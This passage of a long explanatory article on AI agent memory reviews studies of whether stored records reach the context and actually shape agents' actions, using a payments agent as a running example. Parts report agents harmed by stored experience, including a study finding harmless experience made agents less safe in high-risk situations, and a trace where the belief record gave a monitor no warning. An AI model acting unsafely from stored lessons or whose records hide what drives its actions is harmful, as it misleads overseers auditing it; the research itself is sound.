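| Fact in the context for the indirect request | 0.8–5.6% | 2.4–12.0% |
| Fact applied in the answer | 3.2–8.8% | 5.6–14.4% |

In one task the user had a tree-nut allergy. When asked about it directly, a system called xMemory recalled the allergy and the hives the user had developed after eating trail mix. When asked for a macaron recipe, it gave one with 110 grams of almond flour and no warning. It suggested a mango filling to suit the user's "mango obsession", so the search had probably returned a note about the user's tastes but not the one about the allergy. When the allergy was in its context, GPT-5-mini began with a warning and offered a nut-free recipe.

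Searching repeatedly did not help much. One system could search up to fifteen times per request, and it applied the fact in 4.8% of tasks with the small embedding model and 7.2% with the larger one. To find the fact about the cat, an agent would have to search for something like "does the user keep a cat?", so it would have to think of the danger before seeing any sign of a cat.

Removing the search did help. Li and colleagues had a model maintain a profile of the user in a single file of at most 200 lines. They put the whole file into every context, and the agent then applied the needed fact in 68.8% of tasks. But MemoryOS, one of the six systems, also keeps a profile, and the needed fact reached the context in at most 7.2% of tasks. A short profile works only if it contains the right facts, and someone or something has to choose them before knowing what the user will ask.

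The benchmark does not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues selected tasks on which similarity search was likely to fail. They used the small embedding model to select them, which partly explains its poor results. The larger model was not used in the selection and still missed the fact at least 88% of the time. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and an expert who reviewed 100 of its verdicts on whether an answer had applied the fact found 15 too generous and none too strict.

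Some of those generous verdicts came from answers that were right for another reason. In the macaron task, one system mentioned that macarons contain almonds and advised caution "if anyone has allergies", although the user's allergy was not in its context. Someone who knew about the stored record and saw only the answer could easily conclude that the agent had used the record.

Some designs are meant to prepare for future requests when a record is written. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) describes a list of commitments, each with a date or trigger. When the date arrives or the trigger occurs, records linked to that commitment move up the search ranking. This takes little compute because no language model has to run during the search. But it can promote only records that already have some relevance to the request, so it would probably miss the record about the cat. *Prospective Memory for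 Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a system with triggers of this general kind did worse than an agent with no memory on a test of offering help unprompted. The triggers made records easier to reach but did not establish whether it was time to act on them.

### Asking an agent what it remembers

Suppose the payments agent has the record "City grant: no spending on alcohol". An auditor asks which restrictions apply to the city grant, and the agent answers correctly. The next day the finance manager tells it to pay Bell Catering for the summer party. Caterers often charge for wine, but the request resembles the record so little that the harness may leave the record out of the model's context. If it does, the agent pays the whole bill from the grant.

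In both cases the records that reach the model are

r = R(q, M)

where R is the search, q the request and M the store. The auditor's q names the subject of the record, and the finance manager's does not. The correct answer therefore shows that the record is in M and that a direct question can retrieve it. It does not show that the record will be in the context when the agent makes a payment. Li and colleagues note that users judge an assistant's memory by asking what it remembers, which is the kind of request that similarity search handles well.

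Reading the store directly has the same limitation. To find out whether the model had the record when it handled the catering payment, the auditor needs a log of the context for that call. Before the agent handles real money, the auditor can also give it trial invoices from caterers, hotels and event venues, and check whether the grant restriction appears in the context each time.

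## How much a recorded belief changes what the agent does

When the payments agent skipped invoice 4417, its context contained both its own record that the invoice was unpaid and a ledger entry that it was paid. A log of the context would not show which of the two affected the decision. To find out, someone has to change one of them and run the step again.

### The influence test

The influence test replaces the record b with a different record b′, leaves the rest of the context unchanged, and measures how much the agent's choice of action shifts. A common measure is the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities:

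D(b, b′) = ½ Σ | π(a | i, r, b, h, o; θ) − π(a | i, r, b′, h, o; θ) |

where the sum covers every possible action a. D is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the two versions never lead to the same action. For an agent that can only pay or not pay, D is simply the change in the probability of paying.

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Day | Belief record | Ledger output | Probability of paying |
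|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | unpaid | paid | 3% |
| Thursday | paid | paid | 1% |
| Thursday | unpaid | open | 95% |
| Tuesday | unpaid | none | 90% |
| Tuesday | paid | none | 4% |

On Thursday, changing the record from "unpaid" to "paid" lowers the probability of paying from 3% to 1%, so D is 0.02. Changing the ledger output from "paid" to "open" raises that probability from 3% to 95%, so D is 0.92. On Tuesday, when the agent acts without new ledger output, the same change to the record gives a D of 0.86. The test therefore measures a record's influence in the context being tested.

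A tester usually has to estimate these probabilities by running each version many times. Ten runs of each would be enough to reveal the ledger's effect. The tester would need nearly 800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the record's 2-point effect on Thursday at the usual 5% significance level. Finding no effect in a small test is therefore only weak evidence that the record has none.

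The result also depends on what replaces the record, because even a harmless edit can alter behaviour. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested robots whose learned memory consists of numbers. When they repeated a run exactly, the outcome never changed in 388 pairs. When they nudged the stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer could represent, 11.9% of outcomes changed, although the procedure for installing the edit may have caused some of this. Swapping in a memory with a different key fact had no clear effect beyond that of swapping in one with the same fact. They therefore measure the influence of the fact itself as

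ρ(different fact) − ρ(same fact)

where ρ is the share of outcomes that change after a swap. For the payments agent, the same-fact version could be "Invoice 4417 has not been paid". If this rewording shifts the agent's actions as much as "paid" does, the agent isn't responding to the fact.

### Raw records and condensed lessons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, applied this kind of test to agents that store experience from past tasks and reuse it. They call an agent faithful to its experience if changing the experience changes its behaviour. Raw experience is a trajectory, the full sequence of actions and observations from an earlier task. Condensed experience is a short lesson a model has drawn from trajectories. For the payments agent, a trajectory might be the complete log of how it settled last month's invoices,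 and a lesson might be "Check the ledger before paying". Condensed lessons are belief records, although most contain general advice rather than facts about a particular case.

The study covered 13 models and four agent frameworks.

| Framework | Raw experience in the context | Condensed experience in the context |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Up to six successful trajectories from similar tasks | Lessons collected before the test |
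| Dynamic Cheatsheet | The three most similar past problems, with the agent's answers | Reusable strategies, updated after each task |
| ReasoningBank | None | The three most relevant lessons, updated after each task |
| G-Memory (several agents working together) | Trajectories that people selected, and trajectories from the agents' own work | Lessons from past collaboration |

Between them, the frameworks ran in nine environments. Four tested knowledge (HotpotQA, FEVER, GPQA-Diamond and the engineering part of MMLU-Pro) and two tested mathematics (AIME 2024 and the Game of 24). The other three were ALFWorld, a simulated household; WebShop, a simulated shop; and WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites.

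The researchers tried removing each kind of experience completely, and also changed its content in five ways:

| Change | Applied to | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Both kinds | The heading that introduces the experience, with nothing under it |
| Shuffle | Raw | The same steps in a random order |
| Irrelevant | Both kinds | A trajectory from an unrelated task, or a lesson such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
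| Corrupt | Condensed | The original lesson with error markers in place of some words |
| Filler | Condensed | Strings of symbols such as "$$$ ###" |

In one example, the agent has to find out why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia died. The original lesson advises it to look up exact names to avoid confusing people whose names are similar. The corrupted version still tells the agent to "perform a lookup for the exact name", so the agent may well behave much as before. The irrelevant and filler versions are better tests because they remove the advice entirely.

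Interfering with the trajectories lowered success on most tasks, while interfering with the lessons usually made little difference. The clearest figures come from G-Memory, using the model Qwen3-235B on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. With all its experience intact, the system completed 78.4% of tasks. The researchers compared each change against this baseline. Replacing the human-selected trajectories with irrelevant ones reduced success to 47.8%, and emptying the agents' own trajectories reduced it by 6.8 percentage points. Replacing the lessons with symbols reduced it to 77.6%, a difference of one task.

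Zhao and colleagues repeated parts of the study with newer models. GPT-5.2's success on ALFWorld fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when they interfered with the raw experience. With Gemini-3-Pro and ReasoningBank, changing the lessons again did not consistently lower success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 on HotpotQA with its experience intact and between 47 and 56 with altered versions. That result is hard to interpret because the test had only 100 questions and chance alone could move the score by about 5 points.

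Across six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, success rose with size, but every model depended more on trajectories than on lessons. In ExpeL each model writes its own lessons, so the larger models should have had better ones. On GPQA-Diamond and the engineering questions, however, agents were about equally sensitive to changes in trajectories and lessons.

### Replacing lessons with meaningless characters

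The lessons may have so little influence because the trajectories provide the same help in more detail. Google Research's *ReasoningBank* offers a way to check this, because its agents receive no trajectories. Each item in their memory has a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice. Agents with this memory outperformed agents without memory by 8.3% on WebArena when both used Gemini-2.5-Flash.

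Zhao and colleagues used the same model and also found that the memory helped. Removing the lessons lowered the agent's success rate in all four parts of WebArena (a shop, a system for managing a shop's website, a forum and a map service). But corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols, hardly lowered it and in some cases raised it slightly.

The gain from having lessons can be split in two. If S is the success rate under each condition, then

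S(lessons) − S(nothing) = [S(lessons) − S(filler)] + [S(filler) − S(nothing)]

The first bracket is the benefit of the lessons' content, and the second is the benefit of having any text in that position. With ReasoningBank, nearly all the gain was in the second bracket.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gain from symbols may come from superficial features such as the presence of a block of text. The heading may also matter, because it stays in the context when the lessons are removed. In the ExpeL example, the heading labels the text as experience from a similar task and includes an instruction to use it as a reference, which might make the model more careful. Some of the pattern could also be chance, since the forum part has only 106 tasks and the map part 109. The study did not test these explanations separately.

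Better performance with a memory file does not prove that the agent uses the file's contents. Suppose a company gives its payments agent a file of lessons and the agent's error rate falls. If the improvement came from the file's heading rather than the lessons, correcting a line about disputed invoices may not change how the agent handles them.

Other studies have used irrelevant text as a control. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compared data science guides with guidance of similar length on office supplies. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents either a lesson from earlier work on the same software or a passage of everyday sentences. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

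| Tasks and model | Relevant text | Irrelevant text | No added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | 67.5% | 66.9% | 68.3% |
| Coding, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Coding, GLM-5 | 57.4% | 54.3% | 55.0% |
| Coding, Kimi-K2.7-Code | 74.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |

Agents never did better with irrelevant text than with no added text, so these results do not reproduce the ReasoningBank pattern. But they are only weak evidence against it, because every difference from having no added text in the coding tests was small enough to be chance, and the data-science guides did not help, which left no gain to explain. *SkillCenter* (2026) tested a large library of written skills and found that skills retrieved by keyword search never helped more than irrelevant ones. The one skill a task needed was decisive only when the model lacked the knowledge in it.

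### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak influence of condensed lessons to the lessons themselves, the way the model processes its context, and tasks that need no memory.

Many lessons are vague or do not fit the task. To see how such lessons cause harm, the researchers collected WebArena tasks on which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. They sorted the failures into three types. In the first, a lesson distracts the agent from the user's goal. In the second, the agent follows an outdated procedure and does not inspect the page in front of it. In the third, premature inference, the agent assumes from past patterns that something must be true and skips a check. The table gives the range across the four parts of WebArena.

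| Model | Distraction | Overreliance | Premature inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.8–45.2% | 27.3–33.3% | 22.6–50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.9–79.2% | 8.3–12.5% | 12.5–28.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.9–86.7% | 0–11.4% | 6.7–39.1% |

Distraction was the main problem for the two Qwen models, while Gemini's failures were spread more evenly. Some of these percentages may be based on only about 15 failures.

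In the study's example of distraction, a customer asks how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. With lessons, the agent noted that one lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was visible. It answered $2,126.32 from the order list, which the evaluation marked as a failure. Without lessons, it opened a cancelled order, found $350.42 for the goods and $15.00 for shipping, and answered $365.42, which the evaluation marked as a success. But another example from the same shop dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so it cannot have been cancelled in 2022. The order the agent chose with lessons was from October 2022. The verdicts, and therefore the counts in the table, may not be very reliable.

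Examples like this also complicate the claim that agents disregard their lessons. The agent's written reasoning refers to the lesson, and its next action follows the advice. If the lesson caused that choice, it strongly influenced the agent, whichever answer was right. In other cases, agents seem to leave good advice unused. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), which compares how people and language agents learn games, describes agents that have useful strategic statements but do not use them to limit their moves.

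The second proposed cause is that the model gives lessons too little weight compared with other parts of the context. Zhao and colleagues measured this with gradient-based attribution, which estimates how sensitive the model's output is to each part of its input. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which determine how much the processing of one token draws on another. For head k in layer l, the researchers define

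I = Aᵀ ⊙ | ∂L / ∂A |

where A is the table of attention weights between tokens and L is the loss, which is higher when the model finds its output Y less probable. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes when an attention weight changes slightly, and ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. A token therefore gets a high score if the output draws on it heavily and a small change in that attention would make the output more or less probable. The score for a segment s of the context is

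I(s) = (1 / |s|) Σ Σ I[x, y]

where the sums cover every token x in the segment and every token y in the output, and |s| is the number of tokens in the segment. Adding up over heads and layers gives a total for the segment.

This calculation needs too much memory for long contexts, so the researchers used a substitute that needs less. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and averaged the lengths of these gradients. Earlier work had found that this measure correlates strongly with the attention-based score. The researchers applied it to the context just before the agent's last action, in Qwen3 models running ExpeL, and compared the results for the instructions, the lessons, the trajectories and the current task's history.

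The lessons had low scores throughout, whether they were intact, corrupted or irrelevant. Past trajectories had moderate scores, and the current task's history dominated in the later layers. This fits the other results, but attribution scores are an indirect kind of evidence. The gradient describes tiny changes to the numbers inside the model, and the effect of replacing "unpaid" with "paid" could be quite different. A lesson such as "search for the exact name" might also do its work in the first few steps and have little bearing on the final answer. And when the researchers emptied the lessons, the score for the remaining heading went up in the early layers, so a high score doesn't show that a segment contains anything useful. (They call the method Integrated Gradients. The standard method of that name adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, which neither of their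 calculations does.)

The third proposed cause is that some tasks need no memory. The researchers tested ExpeL on 100 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The figures are the number of exactly correct answers.

| Model and question set | Original | Altered trajectories | Altered lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62 | 63–65 | 63–65 |
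| Qwen3-32B, MuSiQue | 48 | 43–47 | 44–47 |
| Qwen3-14B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60 | 55–60 | 56–60 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 37 | 41–42 | 34–44 |

Even irrelevant trajectories did little harm here. Qwen3-14B answered 44 MuSiQue questions correctly when symbols replaced the lessons, seven more than with the original lessons. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these questions from what they had learned in training. That is plausible, but the scores could also mean that the stored experience was unhelpful for these questions.

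### What an unchanged success rate can hide

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of behaviour, but they mostly measured success rates. Changing an agent's record can change its actions without changing how often it succeeds. Suppose the payments agent checks the ledger when its record is "unpaid" but skips the check when it is "paid". If the invoice has been paid, the agent makes no payment with either record, so both runs count as successes even though the record determined whether the agent checked the ledger.

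Gains and losses can also cancel out. Luo and colleagues compare the same tasks with and without a change to the memory. If the change turns u successes into failures and v failures into successes in n pairs, then

net loss = (u − v) / n

share of outcomes changed = (u + v) / n

In a hypothetical test with 100 invoices, changing a lesson might cause 12 new errors and prevent 12 others. The success rate would stay the same, although the change had affected the results for 24 invoices. Zhao and colleagues' table of failures includes only tasks that the agent failed with lessons and solved without them. Calculating the share of outcomes that changed would also require the tasks that the agent solved with lessons and failed without them, and repeated runs to show how many outcomes change by chance.

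Changing an agent's recorded facts can change its behaviour much more than its success rate. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Liu, 2026), an agent had 24 turns to complete a planning task and kept a shortened account of the facts it needed. When Liu replaced facts that the agent could look up again with irrelevant content, the agent made 57% more retrieval calls, but its completion rate did not change significantly. The original facts therefore affected what the agent did, which a study of completion rates alone would have missed. The effect depends on the setting, since Liu found no similar rise after shortening the context of agents on ALFWorld, where they can look around again.

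A change in behaviour doesn't prove that the recorded content mattered. In *VibeMemBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 67.1% of coding tasks both with and without a relevant lesson, but took 2.7 fewer steps on average with the lesson. With irrelevant sentences instead, it took 3.2 fewer. A test therefore needs to record the agent's actions and compare the effects of different content.

Measuring success only on ordinary tasks can also miss effects on safety. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that experience from entirely harmless tasks could make agents less safe in high-risk situations. If the payments agent has stored many lessons about completing payments quickly, they might not change how it handles routine invoices but make it much more likely to pay a fraudulent one.

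Zhao and colleagues' original study rules out some explanations for its results. Competition from trajectories cannot fully explain them, because ReasoningBank has no trajectories. Small model size cannot fully explain them either, because the pattern also appears in much larger models. The tasks were also not all solvable without memory, since removing the trajectories lowered success on most of them.

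The study does not rule out that the lessons were redundant. A model with two successful examples in its context may gain nothing from a lesson drawn from similar ones, and a model without examples may already have learned in training to check exact names. In both cases, the model could be able to use the lesson but act the same way without it. Duplicates cause the same difficulty for factual records, since an agent can keep acting on an old copy after someone changes the one in the store. The study also does not distinguish between vague lessons and a general failure to use short records. A larger model may write better lessons and still write mostly advice that it would follow anyway. Because the study does not compare the agents' actions step by step, it does not show how often changed lessons led to different actions with the same result.

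A stronger test would use short records containing information the model could not get elsewhere. For example, a lesson might give the payments agent an arbitrary approval code for one supplier. If the agent did equally well when the lesson was replaced with symbols, that would be much better evidence that it disregards condensed records.

### Tests in which the content mattered

*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which researchers planted a unique code in a memory within a context of about 27,000 tokens. The model recovered the code in all 22 cases, and it never produced one in the 17 cases without a planted code. The study also measured how much each memory helped on different tasks. Memories that contained the answer to a question raised accuracy from 11.5% to 46.0%. They helped in 36.0% of these cases, compared with 6.8% on matched tasks whose answers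 they did not contain. So the content had a substantial effect, but the model still failed more than half the time with the answer in its context.

Those memories were records of past work, so the result does not show whether short lessons work equally well. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) compared pairs of condensed skills with the same intended scope, one useful and one harmful. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with harmful ones. Extra text alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the harmful skills also added text and did not help. The sample is small, and the study does not estimate the uncertainty in these figures.

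Agents can also learn to depend on their records. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes agents that save notes in files before the harness replaces the rest of their context, and that are trained with rewards for completing the task. The researchers copied each run at the first replacement and continued it with the notes intact, with blank notes, or with notes of similar length from a different task, keeping everything else the same. Average success across four environments fell by 14.1 percentage points with blank notes and by 11.5 with notes from a different task. The small difference between these drops suggests that the benefit came mostly from the notes' content rather than the mere presence of text. The agents probably relied on their notes because much of the original context was gone, whereas ExpeL's lessons sit next to full examples.

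In a follow-up, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when experience enters the context. Most agents receive it either once at the start or at every step. With their method, ExpWeaver, the model can request experience while reasoning about its next action, and the harness supplies it only then. The lessons stay the same. Across seven models and four frameworks, including ReasoningBank, ExpWeaver worked better than either fixed schedule. Models tended to request experience when their predictions of what to write next were less certain.

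When the researchers removed the experience at the points where a model had asked for it, performance fell, and supplying experience at random points did not bring similar gains. This suggests that bad timing partly explains why experience had little influence in their first study. But removing experience takes away both its content and the extra text, and the first study had shown that these can have very different effects. Replacing the experience with symbols at the same points would help separate the two.

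Some agents run an influence test as part of their normal work. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that, before answering a request, compares the results without a candidate memory, with it, and with an altered version of it. The system uses the comparison to choose which memories to include. The extra runs require more computation for each answer, but they could also give an auditor evidence, collected at the time of the decision, of which records mattered.

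## Decisions based on information missing from the record

Suppose someone changes "Invoice 4417: unpaid" to "paid", and the payments agent becomes less likely to pay. The record influences the agent, but information missing from the record may influence it more. For example, the agent may have read, but not recorded, an email the supplier sent on Monday asking the company to wait for a credit note. The influence test doesn't show whether the record contains everything the agent uses from its history, so checking that requires a different test.

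### The sufficiency test

Statisticians call a summary of some data a sufficient statistic if someone who has the summary would learn nothing more from the data itself about the question at hand. Take a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads, which stays the same from toss to toss. To predict the next toss, it is enough to know the number of tosses n and the number of heads k. The order of the results adds nothing. An observer who starts out treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely should put the probability of heads at

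(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimated 50% chance of heads on the next toss. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 60% and the second only to about 51%. A summary containing only "50%" would be enough to predict the next toss but not to update the estimate afterward. If someone had swapped the coin halfway through, the order of the tosses would also matter.

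A belief record b is supposed to do the same job for the interaction history h. If b contains everything in h that matters for the next action, deleting h should make no difference:

π(a | i, r, b, o; θ) = π(a | i, r, b, h, o; θ) for every action a

The sufficiency test runs the agent with and without its full history, keeping the instructions i, the other records r and the latest tool output o the same, and measures the distance between the two sets of action probabilities. Invented numbers for the credit-note case show how this differs from the influence test. With its full history, the agent pays in 10% of runs when the record is "unpaid" and 1% when it is "paid", so the record's influence is 0.09. Without the history, it pays in 90% of runs when the record is "unpaid". The distance between this 90% and the 10% with full history is 0.80, because the email was in the history but not in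 the record.

A pass applies only to the action and context tested. The model's weights θ are on both sides of the equation, so the test cannot detect knowledge from training. A failure can also be misleading, because deleting a long history makes the context much shorter, which can change behaviour by itself. A tester should therefore also try replacing the history with unrelated text of the same length.

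### A complete summary can still fail the test

Coin tosses are useful here because the counts of heads and tails are known to be sufficient to estimate the chance of heads. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models either a list of 64 tosses or just the counts. In six models, they picked cases where the list and the counts led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. An ideal observer would revise both estimates equally.

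In four of the six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary. Only in Qwen3-32B did it move by a similar amount after each, and this was no longer true when the question asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses instead of the probability of heads on the next one.

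The researchers also worked out how many new tosses each starting estimate was worth. They fitted the equation

new estimate = c + A × (share of heads in old tosses) + B × (share of heads in new tosses)

and calculated the weight w = mA / B, where m is the number of new tosses. For an ideal observer, A and B are proportional to the numbers of old and new tosses, so 64 old tosses have a weight of exactly 64. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion weights, the 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 as a list and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

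Written reasoning mostly solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total. They then gave the summary and the list each a weight of 58 to 67 tosses. Among newer proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

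Whether a record is sufficient therefore depends on the model as well as the text. Given the note "Bell Catering: 60 of 64 invoices correct" instead of all 64 invoices, the payments agent might still approve today's invoice but react quite differently if the next two are wrong. Li and colleagues tested only coin tosses, not stored memories, but models probably don't handle messier evidence more consistently.

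### A forecaster with three kinds of memory

Murphy came close to running a sufficiency test on the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, an agent whose structured belief record contains a probability and the evidence for and against it. The agent has up to ten steps to search the web and submit a probability. At each step, the model writes an updated belief and chooses its next action in a single response.

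The agent can run in three modes, which differ in what the model receives at the next step. Here m₀ is the starting context with the instructions and question, m is the context so far, and ⊕ appends text.

| Mode | Next context | What the model can read |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and full history | m ⊕ (belief, action, result) | Everything since the start |
| Belief and latest step | m₀ ⊕ (belief, action, result) | The question, the latest belief, and the latest action with its result |
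| History without belief | m ⊕ (action, result) | Every action and result, but no written beliefs |

Murphy scored the forecasts with the Brier Index. The Brier score of a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The index is

100 × (1 − √(average Brier score))

so perfect forecasts score 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The table shows the effect of adding a belief to the full history, on about 400 questions with five runs each.

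| Model | Index without belief | Change with belief | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

The belief is the model's own summary of text that it can still read, so it adds no outside facts. It could help the model organise the evidence or choose better searches, but Murphy does not know why it helped the two Gemini models and not GPT-5.4. The version with beliefs also included instructions to start from a base rate and to consider how recent and authoritative each source was. The version without beliefs had neither, so these instructions may account for part of the gain.

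The comparison closest to a sufficiency test used Gemini-3.1-Pro on 100 new questions, with two runs in each mode. On the 92 questions for which every run finished, the agent scored 72.72 with its full history and 75.12 with only the latest belief and step. The short memory scored 2.40 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 4.36, so chance could explain it. There is no sign that deleting the older history, as some agents do by design, did much harm. Murphy says the comparison tests accuracy "without establishing that the summary is a sufficient statistic".

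### Why similar accuracy does not show that the information was the same

Like a success rate, an average forecasting score can stay the same even when individual results change. Suppose two agents each forecast two events, neither of which happens. One gives probabilities of 10% and 40%, and the other gives 40% and 10%. Both have an average Brier score of 0.085, although they disagree by 30 points on each event. If the only difference between the agents is that one has its history, the history changed both forecasts without changing the average score.

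In Murphy's experiment, the versions with long and short memories also ran separately from the start, so they could run different searches and collect different evidence. The version with the short memory could repeat a search to recover something it had lost. A stricter test would stop a run partway through, copy the context, delete the older history from one copy, and compare what the agent does next with each.

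A second experiment by Murphy has the same difficulty. A program updated the probability with Bayes' rule, using a model's ratings of how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. On 80 questions, the program scored 65.13 when the model could consult the evidence in the written belief, 65.18 when it could consult summaries of the earlier results, and 65.73 with both. The belief and the summaries may have contained the same useful information. But the program started from market prices and default guesses that already scored 63.08, so neither may have made much difference.

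Results from one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Beyond Memory* (2026) finds that existing methods of condensing an agent's context do not consistently do better than keeping the raw history. One of them, PACE, was competitive on the household tasks in ALFWorld but scored 25 to 28 points below the raw history on another benchmark, LOCA-Bench.

### A forecast that changed at the last step

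The record of a single run can show more than the averages. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. President Trump had ordered in January that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed, and Google Maps had changed its label. WorldAtlas did not display the name in time, so the correct answer was no. Murphy gives this trace of one of the agent's five runs:

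| Step | Probability | Action | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | None | None |
| 1 | 0.05 | Search for both names of the gulf | Attempts to rename places usually fail |
| 2 | 0.65 | Open a WorldAtlas page | Trump has signed the order, and Google Maps has changed its label |
| 3–8 | 0.65 | Several searches | Inconclusive |
| 9 | 0.65 | Search for how WorldAtlas makes its maps | The site uses static map images |
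| 10 | 0.28 | Submit the forecast | Static sites take one to three years to update |

The recorded probability stayed at 0.65 for eight steps, and then the agent submitted 0.28. This change reduced the forecast's squared error from 0.42 to 0.08. In the other four runs, the agent missed the point about static maps, and the average of all five forecasts was 0.57.

Murphy's text says the fall came when the model combined, late in the process, two concerns that were already in its context, and not from a new search result. The concerns were that the WorldAtlas page's address looked like that of an old static page, and that someone would have to edit the site's map images by hand. However, the trace places the evidence about static images at step 9, just before the submission. Both accounts have the evidence in the context by step 10, but they suggest it had been there for different lengths of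 time without affecting the forecast.

The late-synthesis explanation is less certain because of the order of events in the algorithm. The model writes each belief in the same response as its next search request, before the result comes back. If the trace follows that order, the 0.65 at step 9 could not have reflected the ninth search result, which the model could first use in its submission. The fall would then be partly an ordinary response to new evidence, although the page address could still have been in the context since step 2. Rerunning the last step without the ninth search result would help settle this, since a forecast that stayed near 0.28 would point to the older evidence.

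On either reading, anyone who checked the latest recorded probability just before the submission would have expected a forecast of about 0.65. The model added the concern about static maps to its list of evidence only in the response that submitted the forecast. Someone monitoring the belief record would therefore have had no warning, although a reader of the complete log can find the explanation afterwards.

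### Beliefs that change without an update

A long conversation or document can also change what a model says and does, even when nobody has asked it to revise anything. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this by recording a model's answers and choices, giving it a task that filled its context with text, and then repeating the original questions.

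Some tasks were designed to change the model's position. Two models debated a question for ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other. The researchers used moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests, choosing requests that one model would accept and another would refuse. In the other tasks, the model only read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched those figures online, and then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

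The researchers measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposing statements. They measured behaviour by having it choose an action or a tool that implied a position, and another model judged which position that was. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage for behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did not take part in the debates.

| Model | Debate | Online research | Reading |
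|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 1.7 / 9.9 | 13.5 / 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 10.6 / 14.9 | 18.4 / 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 9.5 / 23.6 | 13.0 / 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | 10.8 / 24.7 | 27.2 / 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 10.1 / 8.1 | 12.2 / 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 5.3 / 10.8 | 6.7 / 15.6 |

Some of these changes are probably noise, since a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. But noise alone would not explain why stated beliefs tended to move towards the politics of the text after in-depth reading. In conversations, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

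Asking a model for its opinion could miss many changes in its behaviour. After online research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs but 9.9% of its choices. These totals don't show whether beliefs and choices changed on the same questions, so even similar percentages could hide many mismatches.

The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so in the notation used here, h changed and θ did not. *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng's summary on AIhub, describes Grok 4 as "trained on" the political texts, but in the experiment the texts were only in its context. The models had no belief store, but an agent with one could shift in the same way while every line in the store stayed the same. If the payments agent spent a week reading a supplier's complaints about late payment, it might start to pay disputed invoices more readily, even though its note "Check disputed invoices before paying"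 had not changed.

There may also be no single sentence that someone could copy into the record to close the gap. Geng and colleagues masked the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each survey question and had the models read the texts again. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading the complete conservative texts, and in 83 to 90% of cases with sentences masked. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of the texts matters more than specific information. That may be right, but their method finds sentences by similarity of meaning, which can miss an indirect argument, and 200 sentences are a small part of a long book.

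### Knowledge from training that overrides a tool

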